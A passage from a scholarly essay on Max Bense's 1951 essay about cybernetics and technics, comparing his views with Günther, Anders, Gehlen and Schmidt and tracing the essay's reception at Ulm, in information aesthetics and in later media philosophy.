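Programming is a better candidate, although the Jacquard loom of 1804 already followed instructions on punched cards. The loom could not adjust its sequence of cards according to the state of the cloth. ENIAC's next step could depend on a result it had just computed, and later machines also stored their instructions in memory. If there is a break, it probably lies here, where feedback controls a sequence of stored logical steps. That would suit Bense fairly well, since he stressed both logic and memory. But the four would first have to agree on what counts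 as a difference in kind. Anders would consider what a device does to its users, and by that test a television set may matter more than a calculating machine.

### Two values or more

Hartmann again groups Bense with Günther, arguing that Aristotelian logic cannot continue in the age of Günther's trans-classical machine or Bense's metatechnics, because information has entered as a third term beside subject and object. This is a fair account of Günther but fits Bense less well, since Bense's letter to Paeschke shows that he was excited precisely because engineers had applied a two-valued logic. Bense may have wanted a richer logic for the philosophy of these machines, but Hartmann quotes nothing from him to support this.

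Feedback does seem to cause trouble for two values. Take an old electric doorbell, an example none of these authors uses. When the circuit is closed, current flows through a magnet, which pulls the hammer and opens the circuit. The current stops, a spring returns the hammer, and the circuit closes. So the circuit is closed if and only if it is open, which is a contradiction. The contradiction goes away once the description includes time. Let C(t) be 1 if the circuit is closed at step t, and 0 if it is open. Then

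C(t + 1) = 1 − C(t),

and the values run 1, 0, 1, 0 for as long as someone presses the button. A machine can act on itself without needing a third truth value.

Distinguishing three kinds of thing doesn't require a three-valued logic either. A traffic light has three colours, but "the light is amber" is either true or false. The statement that something is me, another subject, or a mere thing could be true or false in the same way. Schmidt's regulators also don't help Günther's case. A temperature can take any number of values, yet engineers use ordinary logic to reason about the equations that govern it.

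Günther could reply that such a classification treats all three as objects that someone observes, and omits the fact that "you" are also an observer. This is a serious point about subjects, and the traffic light example doesn't rebut it. But Günther would need a further argument to show that extra truth values would capture what the classification omits.

Günther left most formulas out of the book to reach a wider public, which makes this step hard to check. The philosopher Hermann Schmitz disputed the underlying theory in 1962, and Hans Lenk, a philosopher of technology, harshly criticized the book in 1971. The editors of the online text think Lenk failed to understand it, though they concede that Günther still lacked some concepts that would have made it clearer. The most useful evidence would be a sound inference about machines or their users that two-valued logic cannot express, however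 many predicates and time steps it has. Without such an example, the case for more than two values looks weak. Gehlen did not take a side. He mentions three-valued logics as a sign of the times and says they have the same unnatural effect as Picasso's paintings.

### Living among machines

Schmidt was the most hopeful that people could feel at home in a technical world. In a passage from the 1941 article that Ramage and Bissell translate, he tells the engineer that this world is "no wall separating him from nature, but a bridge". He compares it to language, which people also made and placed between themselves and nature, and concludes that the technical world is closer to them than untouched nature is. Gehlen's idea of resonance offers a psychological reason to agree. But Gehlen also compared the upheaval of industrial culture with the change from hunting to farming, and devoted a section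 of his book to the loss of experience.

Schmidt's comparison is a partial objection to Anders. Nobody chooses their first language, and it determines much of a child's world in advance, yet most people are at home in it. So a world can be unchosen without being alien. Anders has a good reply, which is that speakers constantly change their language, while a television audience can do little to change television.

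Bense is closer to Anders than his reputation suggests. In a passage of the 1951 essay quoted by von Herrmann, he writes that no one can consider technics apart from the world process any longer. Technics "draws everything in", consumes more strongly than before, and lends its features to literature, art and music. Five years later Anders said that the system of devices is our world. They differ over the remedy. Bense had argued in "Technische Existenz" that people could make the technical world habitable if they understood it, whereas Anders thought that people could now make more than they could imagine.

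Gehlen and Anders give thin evidence. Gehlen cites young people's love of cars, and Anders cites his own observations of radio and television audiences. Affection for a device can't settle the question, because Anders could treat it as a symptom. Liggieri argues that today's technology adapts to people and that mobile devices "flatter us". Schmidt might have welcomed this, but Anders would surely have found it sinister.

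It would be more useful to find out what people lose by refusing a device, and whether those who understand their machines can change or resist them. The bomb is a hard case for Bense, since the people who built it understood it better than anyone. But some of the strongest protests against such weapons came from scientists. Ramage and Bissell report that Wiener, who had worked on air defence, refused all military funding for his research after the war. Understanding the machines seems to have made him more aware of what they could do.

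### A country of cultural apocalypse?

Hartmann admires Bense for taking up technical existence so radically "in a country of cultural apocalypticists", and says that philosophers took no interest in the new technical logic. He names two prominent writers who warned against technics, Anders and Lewis Mumford. Their warnings are not good evidence of the mood in West Germany, because Mumford was American and Anders, a German who had fled the Nazis, had lived in Vienna since 1950.

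Anders writes that criticising machines had become a matter of civil courage, and that people equated critics with reactionaries more readily in Germany than elsewhere. He was an interested party, and his chief example is one man who called him a "romantic reactionary" at a conference, but his complaint is still hard to reconcile with the idea of a country full of cultural apocalypticists.

Schmidt is the clearest counterexample. He had a general theory of feedback ten years before Bense's essay and saw technics as a bridge to nature. The collection *Automat und Existenz* (2025) shows that he also wrote on cybernetics as an anthropological problem and reviewed the German translation of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Control engineers had their own West German journal, *Regelungstechnik* (1953). Claus Pias (2004), writing mainly about German-speaking countries, describes an enthusiasm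 for cybernetics that lasted about 25 years, until the mid-1970s.

But Schmidt was a physicist and engineer, and few others were like him. Fasol (2002) notes in *Hermann Schmidt* that Schmidt was for many years the only German professor of control engineering. Liggieri also reports that members of the VDI felt compelled to respond to talk of technology as a "demon", which suggests that Hartmann did not invent the pessimism.

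Günther's case is evidence of both German interest in cybernetics and the limits of that interest. He was a philosopher who took cybernetics at least as seriously as Bense did, and universities in Hamburg and Stuttgart gave him a hearing. But he had emigrated in the 1930s, drafted part of his book in Chicago, and complained in 1963 that questions raised by cyberneticists abroad still had too little influence on logic in Germany. According to Bissell, *Cybernetics* did not appear in German until that year.

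Hartmann's picture is therefore about right for university philosophy in 1951, but too broad for German intellectual life as a whole. Of the five writers compared here, only Bense both held a philosophy post at a West German university and had published a favourable philosophical account of cybernetics by that year. He was not the first German to think generally about self-regulating machines, or the only one to welcome them.

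## Later uses and readings of the essay

In the 1950s Bense lectured on cybernetics, brought Wiener to Germany and wrote the foreword to a book on thinking machines. There is good evidence that he influenced many people as a teacher, but it is hard to find evidence that the essay itself influenced anyone in those years. Current scholarly interpretations of the essay were written about sixty or more years later.

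### Cybernetics in a design school

The Ulm School of Design (Hochschule für Gestaltung) took its first students in 1953. Inge Scholl and the designer Otl Aicher had planned a political school. *The Information Department at the Ulm School of Design* (Oswald, 2012) describes how the Swiss artist Max Bill turned their plan into a design school with some political education. Bense taught aesthetics there in the first year and, according to Leopold, began lecture series on philosophy, semantics and cybernetics in 1954.

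Bense also ran the school's Information Department until 1958. A 1952 brochure had promised training modeled on the work of a newspaper's editorial office or a company's advertising department. The 1955 brochure extended the department's range "to the results of cybernetics". The curriculum Bense published in 1956 lists thirty scientific subjects over more than two pages and covers practical writing in two sentences.

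Oswald counts just 25 students in the department's history, seven of whom earned a diploma. In *Max Bense and the Information Aesthetics*, Oswald writes that only the five students of the first two years got the "full dose" of Bense. Bense also lectured to students from the other departments, some of whom found him too demanding.

Gui Bonsiepe, who studied at Ulm, where Bense taught, later led the design team of Cybersyn, a project of the early 1970s that aimed to steer Chile's nationalised industry with up-to-date information from the economy. A military coup ended it in 1973. Any influence Bense had on Bonsiepe's work there probably came from his teaching rather than the essay, because Cybersyn depended on regulation, which hardly appears in the passages that scholars quote from the essay.

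In 1955 Bense invited Wiener to lecture in Stuttgart and Ulm. Leopold connects the lecture, "Artificial Grammars for Universally Applicable Languages", with Leibniz's hope of formalising processes so that people could program them. The subject suited Bense, whose essay had presented Wiener as continuing the work of Pascal and Leibniz. Nothing in Leopold's account of the visit suggests that Wiener had read the essay.

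### Thinking machines and former students

Also in 1955, Elisabeth Walther, Bense's assistant and partner, published *Denkmaschinen*, her translation of *Les Machines à penser* by Louis Couffignal, who directed the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris. Couffignal discusses machines that add and write, then machines that read and select, then universal calculating machines, and asks whether machines can think. Bense's foreword to the translation says that the technics of the second industrial revolution penetrates deeper than before into social and intellectual life. He had expressed much the same idea less plainly in 1951, when he wrote of technics expanding under the skin of the world.

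Gunzenhäuser calls *Denkmaschinen* the first publication in German to go beyond the logical and technical side of the new machines. That is doubtful, since a translation of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* had come out in 1952. Gunzenhäuser also says that Bense recognised the importance of cybernetics "as early as 1954", probably before any other theorist of science, but Bense's essay had appeared three years earlier. Gunzenhäuser, a former student who wanted to honour Bense as a pioneer, relies on the foreword and "Technische Existenz" and never mentions the essay.

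Walther, in *Max Bense's Informational and Semiotical Aesthetics*, also does not mention the essay. To illustrate Bense's interest in cybernetics, she cites a 1952 book in which he predicted that the field would become the queen of all sciences. The two tributes are short and focus on other subjects, so they offer only a hint that even people close to Bense did not consider the essay a landmark.

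Helmar Frank is the clearest example of a cyberneticist trained by Bense. He took his doctorate with Bense and became professor of cybernetics in Berlin. In 1962 he defined cybernetics, in Leopold's paraphrase, as the theory of perceiving, processing and transmitting information. This defines a science and includes nothing about technics blurring the line between material and non-material things. Frank may have known the essay well, but only Bense's influence on him as a teacher is documented.

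Georg Klaus became a leading philosopher of cybernetics in East Germany. Oswald notes that he too had taken his doctorate under Bense, at Jena in 1948. That was three years before the essay, and Bense left Jena before Wiener's book came out. So a student of Bense's could become a cyberneticist without the essay's influence.

Bense lectured in Stuttgart on Mondays for almost 25 years. Gunzenhäuser recalls in the Universität Stuttgart volume that students of every subject, and some from the art academy, were glad to find a seat. People who never read the essay could easily have learned its ideas at these lectures.

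### Measuring works of art

The concept of information led Bense from cybernetics to the measurement of art. In 1928 the mathematician George David Birkhoff had proposed an "aesthetic measure", M = O/C, which divides an object's order by its complexity, and Bense took up the formula in 1954. Soon afterwards he read *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, in which the information in a sign depends only on its probability p and equals log₂(1/p) bits. In a picture made of 64 squares in four equally frequent colours, each square's colour has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits, so the picture carries 128 bits. Bense could calculate this quantity without any judgement of taste. Walther explains that he replaced Birkhoff's complexity with information, and order with redundancy, the proportion by which a message falls short of the most information its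 signs could carry. In a class in 1956, Bonsiepe analysed the colours of one of his own paintings and calculated 191.02 bits. In *An Experimental Syllabus*, Bense planned to treat texts in the same way, from plain functional prose to poetry.

The result leaves out almost everything that people look at in a picture. Shuffling the 64 squares may turn a flower into noise, but the total is still 128 bits. The revised formula also gives odd results at the extremes. A canvas in a single colour would have an infinite measure, because it has full redundancy and no information.

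Frieder Nake, who worked with Bense on computer art, insists on separating a measure from a value, so a high figure does not mean a work is good. That is a fair defence, but it gives critics and designers less reason to care about the figure. Nake also thinks that Bense distrusted talk of meaning because fascism had shown how easily the powerful can manipulate people's emotions. Oswald reports that the designers at Ulm found little use for the method, and that Bense himself published less and less on information theory in the 1960s.

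Bense could have developed most of his later aesthetics without having written the essay. In her 1993 study, Walther names Wiener, Shannon, Weaver and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap as sources for *Aesthetica II* (1956), where Bense brought the concept of information from cybernetics into aesthetics. But one passage in the book, on art that uses random elements, is probably the best trace of the essay's argument in his aesthetics. Bense points out that engineers use such elements to build machines that roughly reproduce the conscious function of arbitrary choice. In the 1951 essay, his example of such a function was memory. By 1956 he had added choice, and he thought artists could use it too.

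Bense soon tried the idea out. According to Bonitz, in 1959 he had a Zuse computer produce the text "jetzt" ("now") from a passage in which Hegel says that the present moment is already gone by the time anyone points to it. Bense published two versions in 1961, each with a statistical value beside it.

### Groundwork for design and art

Leopold gives the essay a larger part in this development. She starts from Bense's 1949 study of mathematics in art, where he concluded that every new artistic style was connected with new mathematical methods. The Renaissance painters' use of Euclid is an example. If artistic form comes down to mathematical form, and machines can do mathematics, machines should also be able to work with artistic form.

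Leopold writes that "these studies" laid the foundation for a cybernetic approach to aesthetics that all creative disciplines could apply. The phrase refers mainly to the work on mathematics and art. She mentions the essay afterwards, as the text in which Bense considered how engineers turn logic into technical procedures, so it would overstate her view to say that cybernetic aesthetics began with the essay.

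In a 1964 article, Bonsiepe and Tomás Maldonado, by then a leading figure at Ulm, wrote that if the decisions open to a designer have a mathematical structure throughout, an algorithm could solve every design task. It would draw on mathematical logic and switching algebra, the algebra of on-off circuits, among other fields. This is very close to Bense's point about logic and engineering, but the two could have reached it in many other ways. Maldonado remembered an "insatiable curiosity" at Ulm about cybernetics, systems theory, semiotics and several other new disciplines, and engineers had known about switching algebra since the late 1930s.

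von Herrmann sees less continuity. He quotes the essay as an early sign that cybernetics was spreading into art and aesthetics, but he thinks that this movement had hardly anything to do with the original research programme. He and Leopold could both be right if Bense's circle kept the concept of information and largely dropped the study of feedback. Frank's definition of cybernetics, which mentions information but not control, fits that picture.

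### A philosophy of the computer

Hartmann describes Bense as having an "ontological theory of the computer", a theory of what kind of thing a computer is. In Hartmann's account, metatechnics lies outside the classical world of things but is inseparable from the people who create and program it.

Hartmann also uses the essay for a theory of his own, and he took the title of his article from it. He argues that photography recorded the world without the alphabet and that telecommunication carried messages without a messenger. In his account, cybernetic technics then went under the skin of the world and opened a "transanthropological space", where it no longer makes sense to keep human life and technology strictly apart. His article is the clearest documented case of a later thinker building on the essay.

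Hartmann extends Bense's essay a long way, from ENIAC to Facebook. ENIAC stood in one room and worked on one problem at a time, whereas Hartmann's examples depend on networks that connect millions of people. Bense's comparison of metatechnics to a telephone exchange does not amount to a theory of networks, but it suggests he might have welcomed the extension.

Bense's later work gives some support to Hartmann's pairing of him with Günther. Walther reports that in *Aesthetica III* (1958) Bense adopted Günther's distinction between "I", "you" and "it", which calls for a logic with three parts. Bense applied the distinction to communication, where a message presents an "it" and connects an "I" with a "you". But Günther's book had come out the year before, so Bense may well have got the idea from it, and the 1958 work is little evidence of which logic he wanted in 1951.

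According to Hartmann, German media philosophers could have started from the kind of machine Bense described much earlier than they did. He calls their present debate belated and partly blames bad terminology. Into the 1990s, German editions of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan still translated "computer" as "electronic brain". The decline of cybernetics may have mattered more. If German enthusiasm for it faded in the mid-1970s, as Claus Pias's account suggests, an essay with "Kybernetik" in its title would have looked dated by the 1980s, when media theory was becoming established in West Germany.

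### How much was there before 1951?

Stewart thinks that Bense's thesis in "Technische Existenz" about how technics shapes human beings underlies his later work on cybernetics, information aesthetics and semiotics, the theory of signs. On this view, the 1951 essay develops a position that Bense already held.

Oswald writes that Bense had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* by 1949, the year of "Technische Existenz". Even if Bense read it before writing "Technische Existenz", this would only slightly weaken Stewart's main claim, because the 1949 thesis doesn't depend on feedback or computers. A bigger problem is that the thesis is so general. It gives a philosopher reason to take any important technology seriously, and could have led Bense to nuclear power or television just as easily.

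Walther traces Bense's aesthetics back to *Raum und Ich* ("Space and I"), which Bense published in 1934 as a student. In it he held that mathematics and art meet in the act of choosing. Information in Shannon's sense also concerns choice, since it depends on the range of signs a sender could have selected. The book is a more specific precursor of the aesthetics than the 1949 thesis. But Walther lived and worked with Bense for decades and had good reason to look for continuity, and the shared word "choice" is weak evidence of it.

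Neither of these roots, as Stewart and Walther describe them, includes the claim that machines can perform functions of consciousness. Bense seems to have needed the new calculating machines and Wiener's book to reach it. So Stewart is probably right about why Bense cared about technics, but in this essay Bense added to his earlier view of what technics could do.

### The letters and the break with *Merkur*

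Bonitz studies Bense through his letters, nearly all previously unpublished. They show that he joined, started and abandoned projects very quickly, often with harsh words. Around 1950 he wrote to Martin Heidegger and Theodor W. Adorno, the two most prominent German philosophers of the period. Both replied hesitantly, and the letters contain little philosophy. Bonitz thinks the three had almost nothing in common on technics except the question itself.

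Bense fell out with many people, so his break with *Merkur* may not have had much to do with the essay or the quarrel over its vocabulary. Bonitz then discusses Bense's efforts to start his own journal. In the mid-1950s Bense and Walther founded *Augenblick*, where he no longer had to persuade an editor that readers would tolerate technical words.
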